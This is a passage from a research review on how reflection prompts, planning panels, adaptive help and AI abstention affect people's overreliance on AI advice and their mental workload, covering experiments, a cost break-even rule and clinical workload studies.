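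Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the assumptions question might work. One participant skimmed a draft and didn't know where to begin checking it. The question prompted them to return to a particular step, where they noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information missing from the source. Participants often reopened the source document while answering either kind of question. Some found the what-if question hard work, and several used it to recheck the plan's logic instead of imagining a different outcome.

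The paper's analysis of accuracy, meaning the share of feedback that correctly identified a fault or its absence, still has a serious problem. The raw results contradict those from a statistical model that adjusts for the task, people's thinking styles and their experience with AI.

| | Rank by raw accuracy | Odds ratio for accuracy in the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | 1 | 0.45 |
| **Both** | 2 | 0.67 |
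| **No questions** | 3 | 1 (baseline) |
| **What-if** | 4 | 1.24 |

An odds ratio below 1 should mean lower accuracy than with no questions, so the model exactly reverses the ranking of the groups. Adjustment can shift groups slightly, but the researchers assigned people in rotation, and the groups did not differ significantly in thinking style or use of AI. The model also shows higher accuracy on plans with a fault, although raw accuracy was lower on those plans.

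The most likely explanation is that the model predicted inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. This is an inference, but that single coding mistake would explain both reversals. If so, the odds of accurate feedback were about 2.2 times as high with the assumptions question as with no questions (1 ÷ 0.45). With a p-value of 0.002, this would be the study's best evidence that the question helps. Correcting the coding would also reverse the study's finding that people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking were less accurate. Until someone checks the coding, the model is poor evidence for or against any of the questions.

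### Planning before the AI writes

A scaffold can also come before the AI has produced anything to check. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 people in the US each wrote two briefs with a chatbot. One brief advised a city on a four-day week for its employees, and the other advised a client on introducing hybrid work.

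For the first brief, 153 of them had to plan. After they typed a request, they saw a panel of AI-generated questions about what message they wanted to convey, who the reader was, what the reader should do and how detailed the brief should be. The AI then used their answers to generate a second panel, with choices of analysis, structure and issues to consider. It wrote a draft only after both panels. The other 144 people used the same chatbot without the panels. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

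| | First brief: no panels | First brief: panels | Second brief: never had panels | Second brief: had panels before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time (minutes)** | 16.4 | 27.8 | 10.6 | 10.8 |
| **Overall load (1 to 10)** | 3.96 | 4.71 | 3.93 | 4.08 |
| **Mental demand** | 4.88 | 5.40 | 4.86 | 4.73 |
| **Feeling rushed** | 4.20 | 5.23 | 3.79 | 4.06 |
| **Frustration** | 2.59 | 3.59 | 2.85 | 3.04 |

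Overall load is the average of five NASA-TLX items, again without physical demand. On the first brief, the panels raised it by 0.75 points, equivalent to about 8 points on a 100-point scale. This is the clearest evidence in the four studies that a scaffold made work more burdensome.

The rise in mental demand (0.53 points, 95% interval −0.04 to 1.09) was less certain, and could have been anything from nothing to a substantial increase. People felt more rushed and more frustrated, each by about a full point, and both increases were clearly significant. They also found it harder to prompt the AI, manage the tool and keep track of their ideas.

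Some of the extra demand of prompting was probably unnecessary. In their comments, people complained about having to specify everything at the start and about choosing between goals they didn't feel qualified to rank. But the panels were meant to make people work out what to ask for, so the extra demand may have been partly useful.

A language model graded the briefs from 1 to 4 on each of seven criteria, such as the quality of the argument. Its first grades were sensitive to layout, and the briefs written with the panels had more headings, so Kewenig and colleagues removed the formatting and graded the briefs again. The panels raised the average grade by 0.089 points (95% interval 0.023 to 0.155). This is the same as about six in ten briefs each gaining one point on one criterion.

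Human raters saw a larger difference. In a sample of 107 briefs, they rated the first briefs 0.44 points higher if the writer had used the panels. The biggest gain was in how feasible the recommendations were. The raters saw the original formatting, which may have affected their scores, and those scores agreed only moderately with the model's.

The improvement took 11 extra minutes, a 70% increase. Kewenig and colleagues found the same gain in quality after adjusting for time, but the panels were the main reason people took longer, so the adjustment can't show what people would have achieved with 11 more minutes and no panels. A group with only a minimum time would have been a better test.

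The study's main weakness for this report's question is that it measured the quality of the writing, not whether people accepted wrong advice. A brief can be clearly argued and still repeat a false claim from the AI. The closest measure was the credibility of the evidence, which the model graded slightly higher with the panels, but the researchers planted no errors for people to catch. The study therefore can't show whether planning reduces overreliance or increases underreliance.

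### Adding a second question

Of the four research teams, only Ghosh and colleagues tested whether asking two questions works better than asking one. They found no significant difference in overreliance or underreliance between people who answered both questions and those who answered one or none. People who answered both rated the questions as more mentally demanding than people who got only the assumptions question (p = 0.01).

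Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the extra question divided people's attention too much. A simpler possibility is that the what-if question was unhelpful. In the raw results, the accuracy of the group with both questions was between that of the other two question groups, which would be expected if a useful question were followed by a poor one. The assumptions question always came first, so the what-if question may also have distracted people just before they gave their verdict.

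The result is therefore evidence against this particular pair of questions. Two questions that direct people to different evidence might do better, such as whether the AI used the right source and whether it left anything out. A designer can test such a pair by checking whether adding the second question helps users catch errors they missed with the first alone.

The design also combined two planning panels, one for setting goals and one for breaking the task into parts. Kewenig and colleagues tested them only together, so either panel might have produced most of the benefit or most of the frustration. Anyone adopting the design should test each panel alone before asking users to fill in both.

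### Felt helpfulness and measured benefit

People's ratings of how helpful a scaffold was can overstate or understate its benefit. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, the group with both questions gave significantly higher helpfulness ratings than the groups with only one, but was no better at judging the plans. In the writing study, people who used the panels produced better briefs but rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control of it.

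Ghosh and colleagues write that people found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question, even though it worked less well. Participants' ratings don't support this, because the difference between those two groups was not significant. Among the 12 people who tried both in the interviews, six preferred the assumptions question and four preferred the what-if question.

One reason for the mismatch is that people notice the effort a scaffold takes but don't know how well they would have done without it. Someone who spent 28 minutes on a brief doesn't know what they would have written in 16. Answering more questions may also feel thorough whether or not it reveals a mistake. Judging by the described procedures, neither experiment told people how well they had done before asking for ratings, so they had little else to base their ratings on.

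However, low ratings of the AI aren't necessarily a mistake. Kewenig and colleagues asked how helpful the AI was, not how helpful the planning was. People who had set the goals and chosen the structure themselves could reasonably give the AI less credit. A clearer questionnaire would have people rate the AI and the scaffold separately, then say whether they would choose to use the scaffold again.

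That last question matters because people can refuse an optional scaffold. Kewenig and colleagues expect many to do so when a tool feels unhelpful, since its benefits appear only once the work is finished. How helpful a scaffold feels is therefore useful for predicting whether people will keep using it, but researchers need scored decisions or graded work to find out whether it helps.

### What remains after the scaffold is removed

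A demanding scaffold would be much easier to justify if people kept the benefit after the scaffold was removed. The writing study tested this with a second brief. People who had used the panels on the first brief wrote the second without them and still scored slightly higher, by 0.070 points (95% interval 0.004 to 0.136). The human raters found a gain of 0.43 points, about the same as on the first brief.

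The extra burden mostly disappeared. Both groups took just under 11 minutes, and the difference in overall load fell to a nonsignificant 0.15 points (95% interval −0.22 to 0.51). On a 100-point scale, that interval is about −2 to 6, so any remaining burden was probably small. None of the individual load items differed significantly either.

The most likely reason for the better briefs is that people had learned to give the AI clearer instructions. Kewenig and colleagues scored everyone's prompts for the second brief on how clearly they stated the goal and divided up the work. People who had used the panels averaged 14.4 out of 39, compared with 11.1 for those who hadn't. But about 37% of the people who had used the panels and 44% of the others made little effort, pasting in much of the task's wording as a prompt. The researchers scored these prompts as zero.

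People who used the panels may also have remembered more. Three days later, 54% of them could name the topic of a brief when asked about the second one, compared with 38% of the others. Only about half of the participants answered this follow-up, and the estimates were very imprecise. Naming a topic is also easy and doesn't show that people understood or remembered the arguments.

The carry-over in quality is promising, but the evidence for it is limited. The lower end of the interval is barely above zero, and people wrote both briefs in the same session, on similar tasks. They may have reused a structure that was fresh in their minds. The study can't show whether the habit would last a week or transfer to a different job.

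Carry-over could also work in the opposite direction, with people relying more on the AI once the scaffold is removed. Ashktorab and colleagues found hints of this in their staff-policy experiment. Kewenig and colleagues can't rule it out, because they measured quality but not copying. Their participants could have written better prompts but checked the resulting drafts less carefully.

None of these studies tested whether users keep rejecting wrong advice after a scaffold is removed. A researcher could test this by giving one group the aid with the assumptions question and another group the plain aid for a block of cases, then giving both groups the plain aid for a second block that includes some wrong advice. Repeating the second block a week later would show whether any benefit lasted. If it did, an organization could use the question as training and spare experienced users the effort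 of answering it every time.

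## Deciding how much effort to ask for, from whom and when

A scaffold that takes effort may still be worth having if it prevents serious mistakes. Experiments alone can't settle whether it is, because the harm a mistake does depends on the job. A designer has to consider a scaffold's measured effects together with the harm mistakes do in a particular workplace, and can then look for ways to ask for effort only where it helps most.

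### A break-even rule

For a single decision, a scaffold pays if the benefit of accepting less wrong advice is greater than the harm of rejecting more right advice plus the cost of the added effort:

(1 − *p*) × *O* × *W* > *p* × *U* × *R* + *E*

- *p* is the chance that the AI is right.
- *O* is the fall in overreliance, and *W* is the cost of accepting wrong advice.
- *U* is the rise in underreliance, and *R* is the cost of rejecting right advice.
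- *E* is the cost of the added effort.

In the invented example from the section on scoring reliance, scaffold A cut overreliance from 70% to 40% but raised underreliance from 5% to 20%. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and the scaffold adds a minute per case, worth £0.50. The table also includes scaffold B, which cut overreliance by the same amount but raised underreliance by only 2.5 points. Suppose it also adds a minute per case.

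| | A: errors cost £100 and £20 | A: both cost £20 | B: errors cost £100 and £20 | B: both cost £20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Less wrong advice accepted** | £6.00 | £1.20 | £6.00 | £1.20 |
| **More right advice rejected** | −£2.40 | −£2.40 | −£0.40 | −£0.40 |
| **Added effort** | −£0.50 | −£0.50 | −£0.50 | −£0.50 |
| **Result per case** | **£3.10** | **−£1.70** | **£5.10** | **£0.30** |

If accepting wrong advice costs £100 and rejecting right advice costs £20, scaffold A gains £3.10 per case. If both errors cost £20, it loses £1.70 per case. If rejecting right advice costs £20, it breaks even when accepting wrong advice costs about £48.

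The inputs will be uncertain, so it helps to check whether plausible values change the answer. If the rise in underreliance were anywhere from 5 to 25 points, Scaffold A would still gain between £1.50 and £4.70 per case with the unequal costs, and would still lose money with the equal ones. So a better estimate of the error costs would be more useful here than a larger experiment.

Estimates of the effects should come from a pilot with the intended users where possible. In the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, who may behave differently from loan officers or doctors.

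Effort is the hardest part to value in money. The £0.50 covers a minute of paid time but not how unpleasant that minute is. Effort discounting, the method from the maze experiments, could put a value on the unpleasantness. Comparing the scaffold with an equally long delay would show how much of that value comes from thinking rather than waiting. A designer who can't run such a study can calculate a break-even value instead. With the unequal costs, scaffold A is worth using as long as the added effort is valued at less than £3.60 per case.

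### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats each decision in isolation. A minute of extra thought may be easy on the first case of the day and exhausting on the sixtieth, by which time the scaffold has taken an hour. Users who see the same prompt repeatedly may also learn to answer it without engaging, De Jong cautions, much as people dismiss familiar warnings. The organization would then keep spending the time for less benefit.

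Learning can make a scaffold more or less worthwhile over time. The writers who had used planning panels wrote slightly better briefs after the panels were removed, and a benefit like that could justify a scaffold that at first demands more effort than it is worth. But de Jong also suggests that people may come to reflect only when a system prompts them, so that the scaffold replaces the habit it was meant to build. Most studies last a single session, which is too short to show which effect occurs.

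Users may also abandon the aid. Suppose people are right 70% of the time without it and 82% of the time with the plain version, and every error costs £20. Each person who gives up the aid then loses £2.40 per case, while each person who stays gains £0.30 per case from scaffold B. Ignoring any difference in working time, the scaffold does more harm than good if more than one user in nine leaves. Organizations can leave too, and De Jong points out that an employer that measures output will find a rival product more attractive if it offers the same AI without the added steps.

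### Asking for effort on selected cases

A designer can apply the rule to each case if the AI gives a reliable estimate of its chance of being right. If both errors cost £20, scaffold A is worth using only when that chance is below 61%. If they cost £100 and £20, it is worth using whenever the chance is below 89%. These thresholds assume that the scaffold has the same effects on uncertain cases as on others, which the designer should test in a pilot.

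In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), a system learned which kind of help to give. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as an obese cook who wanted to become more flexible. For each case, the system could show nothing, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

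The researchers first gave 142 people varied kinds of help and recorded what happened. They divided the cases into 64 situations, defined by five things: the principle that decided the case, whether the AI was right, how well the person had done on that principle so far, how much they knew at the start, and their need for cognition. A method called Q-learning then gave a score to each type of help in each situation, based on this reward:

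reward = (1 − λ) × right answer now + λ × right answer on a later test without AI

The system optimized only for accuracy on the current case when λ was 0, and for learning when λ was 1. At λ = 0, each score was roughly the share of correct answers people had given in that situation with that type of help. The finished policy picked the highest-scoring help each time. Each score was based on only about 13 decisions on average, because the 3,408 decisions were spread over 64 situations and four types of help.

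Even so, in two new experiments, with 316 and 964 people, those who used the accuracy policy were significantly more accurate than those who always got a recommendation and explanation. In the second, they were also more accurate than people who got explanations alone or help chosen at random. People low in need for cognition reached 77% accuracy in that experiment, with an AI that was right 73% of the time.

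Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy. In the second experiment, no policy produced significantly more learning than the others in the main comparison.

The researchers also asked people how mentally demanding the task was. In the second experiment, the answers did not differ significantly between the six policies. With about 80 people per policy in each need-for-cognition group, differences smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations could have gone undetected. There was no sign that the gain in accuracy required much more effort, which makes sense because the policy worked mainly by hiding bad advice.

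The main weakness of the result is that the researchers used the correct answer to measure the AI's "uncertainty", so the policy could withhold advice exactly when the advice was wrong. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic. In a choice between two options, an AI that could detect that its suggestion was wrong could recommend the other one.

Suppose users of the invented plain aid, who get 82 of 100 cases right, would be right 70% of the time without advice. If the aid hid all 20 wrong suggestions and no right ones, they would get 90 cases right. If it hid 12 of the wrong suggestions and 16 of the 80 right ones, they would get only about 83 right. The gain could be even smaller if the cases that are hard for the AI are also hard for people.

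The method could still help manage effort. In a later version of the work, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues list enjoyment of the task as another possible reward. A designer could likewise subtract points for mental demand, so that the system would choose a demanding form of help only when the expected gain in accuracy was large enough. The two experiments didn't test such a policy.

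### When time is short

Extra effort has a bigger downside when other work is waiting. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had 316 people spend 20 minutes prescribing medicines to fictional aliens. Each case was a logic puzzle that listed the alien's symptoms and the rules connecting them to treatments. The best medicine earned full marks, and one that worked but used fewer of the symptoms earned half. The AI averaged 70% on this scale.

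Some participants saw the AI's advice immediately, some saw it only after giving their own answer, some had no AI, and the rest had a random mix of these three conditions. Half of the participants had a countdown for the session and a suggested limit of one minute per puzzle.

| | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No timer: advice first** | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| **No timer: own answer first** | 79% | 79 | 36% |
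| **Timer: advice first** | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| **Timer: own answer first** | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Overreliance here includes accepting the half-mark medicines. When people saw the advice immediately, the timer significantly raised overreliance, from 41% to 59%. A study without time pressure may therefore underestimate how often people accept wrong advice in a busy clinic.

With the timer, answering first reduced overreliance but took 14 seconds longer and made no significant difference to accuracy. With advice first, at 41 seconds per puzzle, a person can do about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and earn the equivalent of 22 full marks. Answering first, at 55 seconds, they can do about 22 and earn 17. Advice first is therefore better if the aim is to treat as many patients as possible, while answering first would make sense only if mistakes were costly. If the 2-point difference in accuracy were real,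 and time cost £0.50 a minute, answering first would be worthwhile once a mistake cost more than about £6. In an emergency room, a minute may be worth far more than the doctor's pay, because another patient is waiting.

Time pressure can also affect how people work after it ends. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the same researchers switched the timer on and off every five minutes. People who started without the timer worked faster in their second untimed block than in their first, apparently because they had learned to hurry during the timed block. An office that rushes its staff during busy periods can't assume that they will return to careful checking afterwards.

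Without the timer, mixing types of help also increased overreliance on immediate advice, compared with always giving immediate advice. Researchers call this the scarcity effect. It didn't appear with the timer, perhaps because overreliance was already high. Anyone using a scaffold on selected cases should therefore also measure overreliance on the cases without it.

### Adjusting help to the person

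Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two equal groups by how much they overrelied on the AI, and a person's group in the first half of the session predicted their group in the second. Among the half who overrelied more, whom they called overreliers, answering before seeing the AI's advice raised accuracy on hard puzzles under time pressure from 55% to 70%. The others were about as accurate either way and faster with immediate advice. This suggests asking only overreliers for the extra effort, and only on hard cases. But the pattern comes from an exploratory analysis of a mixed group that probably contained only a couple of dozen overreliers.

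In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tested personalized help with the same kind of puzzle. To identify overreliers quickly, they used probe questions, on which the AI was set to give wrong advice. In a first experiment with 147 people, whether someone accepted the advice on two probes was enough to classify them as an overrelier or not with 92% accuracy. Adding response times or personality scores didn't improve the accuracy. Easy probes worked better than hard ones, presumably because almost anyone follows the AI on hard questions.

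In the main experiment, 526 people answered two probes, which took about six minutes on average, and then received one of four policies. The personalized policy gave overreliers immediate advice when the advice was at least partly right and no advice when it was wrong. It made everyone else answer before seeing the advice on easy puzzles where the advice was at least partly right (about 40% of all puzzles), and gave them immediate advice on the rest. A second policy gave each group the help intended for the other. The next table shows accuracy relative to the AI's, in percentage points.

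| | Overreliers: accuracy | Overreliers: seconds | Others: accuracy | Others: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Personalized** | +3 | 32.5 | +5 | 50.6 |
| **Other group's help** | −3 | 37.5 | +8 | 39.8 |
| **Advice always first** | −3 | 31.0 | +9 | 43.5 |
| **Random help** | −10 | 39.1 | +9 | 48.6 |

Overreliers were significantly more accurate with the personalized policy than with any other, and it took them almost no longer than always seeing advice first. For the others, accuracy didn't differ significantly between policies, but the personalized one made them about 7 seconds slower than always seeing advice first. Across all participants, personalizing didn't significantly improve accuracy.

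The help designed for overreliers also worked well for everyone else. With it, they were 8 points more accurate than the AI and took only 39.8 seconds. Based on the table, giving everyone that help would have produced an average accuracy about 6 points above the AI's in about 36 seconds, compared with 4 points and 42 seconds with personalization. The researchers didn't plan this comparison, but it suggests that hiding wrong advice produced the benefit and that sorting people added little. Here too, the system had information about when the advice was wrong.

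The slowdown probably happened because people learn a way of using the AI early on. In the first experiment, they saw mixed help for ten minutes, and those who weren't overreliers learned to check the advice. In the second, the help changed after the two probes, and people who weren't overreliers accepted 41% of the completely wrong advice under the personalized policy, compared with 18% under random help. This analysis was exploratory, but a new user may need some time with varied help before a system settles on one kind.

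Overreliers also reported putting in less effort and feeling less pressure in both experiments, although the difference in pressure was not significant in the second. These results compare different kinds of people, so they don't show that making overreliers work harder would help them judge advice better.

A person's reliance may also vary during a session. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes help that adapts to the user's current trust in the AI. Each task had 30 problems, and the AI was right 71% or 64% of the time. Adaptive help improved accuracy by up to 20%, and pauses at selected moments reduced overreliance. Participants all gave their own answer before seeing the advice, so these gains were in addition to any benefit from answering first.

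### An AI that declines to answer

An aid can also save its users effort by giving less advice, which researchers call AI abstention. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to it. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as how to invest $5,000 for three to five years. Each decision had two good options and two or three poor ones. People chose, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer.

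One group got advice every time. The other group learned that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to be valuable, and on two decisions in the middle the AI displayed "No advice available." The researchers picked those two decisions at random and kept all the advice correct, so any difference had to come from how people reacted to the missing advice. On the last two decisions, both groups received advice that differed from their own answer, and switching to it counted as acceptance.

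| | Advice every time | With abstention |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-rated experts: advice accepted** | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| **Everyone else: advice accepted** | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| **Self-rated experts: perceived burden (1 to 5)** | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| **Everyone else: perceived burden (1 to 5)** | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The "experts" were the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest. The effects of abstention on both acceptance and burden differed significantly between the experts and everyone else, but the fall in acceptance among everyone else was not significant by itself.

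Abstention seems to have kept experts from losing interest. Among experts whose first answer was poor, acceptance fell from 56.7% early on to 41.4% later in the group with constant advice, but rose from 60.6% to 67.2% in the group with abstention. The fall was not quite significant, but it is striking in a 15-minute session with advice that was never wrong.

The measure of burden averaged agreement with three statements: that understanding the AI was mentally demanding, that it was difficult to assess when to rely on it, and that it took effort to recognize which of its information was important. A drop of half a point equals about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Because all three statements concern dealing with the AI, the measure leaves out the work of deciding alone, which abstention adds. A study of total effort would also need the mental demand item from the NASA-TLX.

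Wolczynski and colleagues argue that lower burden explains the higher acceptance, but they estimate that it accounts for 2.3 percentage points, while acceptance among experts rose by 15. People also rated the burden after making all their decisions, so those who found the advice useful may have remembered it as less tiring.

The constant-advice group was also at a disadvantage on the two decisions where the other group got no advice. Its members were advised to choose the second good option even if they had already chosen the first. Experts may therefore have tired of unhelpful corrections rather than of advice in general. The researchers found no sign that people who encountered more disagreement accepted less advice later, but they had few experts to test this on.

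Because the advice was always correct, the experiment could not measure overreliance. Real systems would withhold advice when they were unsure, which should prevent some mistakes. Some evidence suggests that this works even when the right answers aren't known in advance. According to Swaroop and colleagues, Noti and Chen trained a model on past decisions about reoffending to show advice only when the AI was more likely to be right than the person, which improved overall performance.

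Having the aid withhold advice when it would add little is a promising way to reduce effort for confident, experienced users. But it takes help away from people who depend on the aid, with no measured reduction in their effort.

### Objections to adaptive help

Adaptive help can do harm if the system misjudges its user. Two probes classified people well in the alien puzzles, but about 37 people saw each type of probe, and the probes seem to have counted towards the overreliance rate they predicted. Overreliers who got the wrong policy were 6 points less accurate, while other users who got the wrong policy lost no detectable accuracy and worked faster. If the system is unsure about a user, it would therefore be safer to treat them as an overrelier, as long as the system is good at spotting its own errors.

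Probes are also risky outside a laboratory, because someone may act on the false advice. Airport baggage screening already includes test items, and a hospital could do something similar with old cases whose outcomes it knows. Staff should know that such tests exist, although this might make them more suspicious of good advice. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* presents an alternative called Modiste, a tool that starts with no information about a person and learns from their decisions which form of support helps them. It avoids planting errors, but it needs feedback on whether decisions were right, and for a loan that may take years.

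De Jong's objection concerns autonomy. A system that decides how much help professionals need has to judge their competence, and they lose some control over their own development. An experienced doctor may feel insulted when advice is withheld. Letting users choose seems fairer, but the people who most need a scaffold may be the least likely to choose it. The system could adapt to the case rather than the person, for example by requiring everyone to answer first when the AI is unsure, so that nobody is labeled careless. In the alien experiments, overreliers felt they had less choice. But the researchers compared kinds of people rather than policies, so it remains untested whether personalized help makes people feel they have less choice.

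The third worry is that adaptive help will fail people low in need for cognition, because they are less likely to use anything that takes initiative. When Buçinca and colleagues offered exercise advice behind a button, people low in the trait opened it 21% of the time, compared with 52% for people high in it, so advice on request usually doesn't reach the low group. When given only an explanation, they learned more than people who also got a recommendation, but they also overrelied more, perhaps because they thought about a misleading explanation and found it convincing.

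The accuracy policy avoided both problems and improved decisions for both groups. It also gave the two groups similar help, with no significant difference, so a designer who cares only about accuracy may not need to measure need for cognition. The trait did affect which help was best for learning, so an employer who wants staff to improve would have more reason to measure it. But the learning gain did not recur in the larger experiment, so measuring the trait is hard to recommend yet even for that purpose.

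## Checking the load once the aid is in daily use

An hour-long study can't show how fatigue and the habit of dismissing prompts build up when a loan officer uses the same aid all day for years. It also can't show slower changes in the job. A manager who notices that the officer finishes cases faster may assign more of them, and an officer who rarely decides cases alone may get worse at deciding them.

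### Load during a ten-hour task

Lepine and colleagues followed people for much longer than most experiments do. They gave 34 finance professionals up to ten hours to value a fictional tire manufacturer and let them choose how much to use GPT-4o, now an old model. But this was a set task, paid at $75 an hour, rather than the participants' own work.

To estimate load from the chat transcripts, the researchers split the valuation into subtasks and marked more than 8,500 places where the user or the AI mentioned one. They then calculated two scores:

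- Intrinsic load depends on the subtask. Each one has a rating on seven features, such as how much evaluation it takes and how closely it depends on other subtasks, and the score is the sum.
- Extraneous load is high when the AI's reply doesn't match what the user is working on. If someone asks how to project cash flows and the AI explains how to choose comparable companies, the reply is still about valuation but counts as straying.

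Experts graded 101 parts of each finished report from 0 to 5. For each standard deviation increase in load, a part's grade was about 0.47 points lower for extraneous load and 0.15 points lower for intrinsic load. Using more of the AI's text was associated with higher grades (0.35 points). The link between extraneous load and lower grades was weaker among more experienced people.

Lepine and colleagues also rank three AI behaviors that created clutter by how harmful they were, with raising subtasks the user hadn't asked about first, followed by drifting off topic and leaving out part of the request. But when they analyzed all three together, only raising unrequested subtasks was significantly linked to lower grades. A disorganized message from a user was often followed by another, but a cluttered reply from the AI had no detectable effect on how the user wrote next.

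The study is decent evidence that cluttered chats go with worse work, but it is correlational, so a hard subtask could have confused both the user and the AI and lowered the grade. It is much weaker evidence about how tired people were, because the scores describe the text of a conversation, and the researchers checked them against readability formulas and an AI's estimates of load but not against people's own ratings. The study also provides no figures for overreliance or underreliance, because it measured how much of the AI's text people used, whether or not that text was correct.

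Marking 8,500 passages by hand is far too much work for routine monitoring. An organization with a chat-based aid could instead read a small sample of transcripts each month and count how often the aid raises something the user didn't ask about.

### Workload in hospitals and clinics

The largest collection of load ratings from people's own jobs is probably in medicine. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of 2,885 clinicians. Thirteen of the studies tested AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Checking a scribe's draft is similar to checking a decision aid's advice, although a scribe doesn't recommend a decision. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* cites a study in which 70% of draft notes had at least one error.

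The best of the scribe studies is a 12-week randomized trial with 238 physicians. Task load fell by 39.9 points with one scribe and 31.7 with another. Gong and colleagues summarize the scribe studies as showing NASA-TLX reductions of 24 to 40 points, but this trial used a four-item version, whose scores usually run from 0 to 400. If they do here, the reductions equal about 10 and 8 points on the ordinary 100-point scale, which is still worthwhile. The evidence on mental demand alone is less certain. When the reviewers combined the two studies with comparable ratings of it, the average fell, but the 95% interval ran from a very large fall to a large rise.

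The results for aids that support a decision are mixed:

| Aid | Setting | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| **Blood transfusion support (2023)** | Simulation, one session, 44 clinicians | NASA-TLX 57.1, against 64.5 with paper |
| **Pediatric guide (2019)** | Simulation, one session, 32 physicians | Mental workload 6.3, against 11.8 without it |
| **Sepsis alert (2025)** | Pediatric emergency department, six months, 40 clinicians | NASA-TLX rose from 43 to 57 |
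| **Prostate scan reading (2024)** | Radiology department, six months, 91 cases | No significant change, but reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes |

Workload fell with the two aids tested in simulations but not with the two tested in working departments. The setting may not explain the difference, because the aids were different and the studies in working departments were before-and-after comparisons without control groups. Even so, an organization that has measured workload only in a simulation should measure it again after launch.

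A low score is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the AI's errors people caught. None of the 21 studies used a validated measure of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* studied an AI scribe in a network of emergency departments and found lower NASA-TLX scores and less typing. But it cautions that checking drafts may have replaced some of the work of writing them, and suggests that future studies separately measure the burdens of writing, editing and staying alert.

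Experiments with planted errors show how large the problem could be. In one experiment Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

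False alarms had a smaller effect in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine people read 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%, though each group's figures come from only 30 ratings. Both experiments suggest that monitoring reports should show new staff's results separately, because a good average can hide a few people who follow almost all of the AI's advice.

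### More cases, ignored alerts and fading skill

The time an aid saves doesn't necessarily become rest. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study of 8,581 US clinicians in which the 1,809 who adopted an AI scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on notes per eight scheduled hours. *Beyond Time Saved* cites evidence from multiple sites of similarly modest time savings and a modest increase in weekly visits.

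Suppose an aid cuts the time for a loan application from eight minutes to six. An officer who spends eight hours a day on applications can then handle 80 instead of 60. If the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, the officer gets wrong advice on 16 cases a day instead of 12, and at an overreliance rate of 40% accepts it in about six cases instead of five. Each case may feel as demanding as before, so ratings of single cases would miss the change, which is why the number of cases also belongs in the record.

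People can start to ignore a prompt that appears too often, as hospital alerts show. In 2023, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. Staff had some reason to ignore the alerts, because the model produced many false alarms, missed two thirds of cases, and was much less accurate before doctors themselves suspected sepsis. A low response rate may therefore reflect sensible judgment about a poor prompt as well as a bad habit. To tell which, someone has to check whether people still respond when the prompt is justified.

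Loss of skill is harder to see because the aid hides it while it is running. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* mentions a risk that clinicians become less vigilant once assistance is withdrawn. They might have forgotten how to judge a scan, or might only have lost the habit of searching all of it. Either would matter when the system fails, and an organization can detect it only by having people decide some cases without the aid.

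### Surveys of mental strain

The management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) ran two large surveys on this subject in 2026. It advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusions.

BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) coined the phrase "AI brain fry" for mental fatigue from using AI tools too much or constantly monitoring them. It draws on a survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that the researchers, some from the University of California, Riverside, found that 14% of the AI users had ever experienced it. The people most at risk used several tools or supervised several AI agents. ITPro gives rates of 26% in marketing, 18% in software development and about 9% in management and leadership.

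Asking whether people have "ever" had brain fry sets a low bar, and the 14% figure means little without knowing how many people find the same work exhausting without AI. The survey also linked brain fry to more errors and a greater wish to quit, but unhappy or overworked people might report all three. It did not find that AI is tiring in general, and according to BCG's summary, AI can help people avoid emotional exhaustion when it replaces repetitive tasks.

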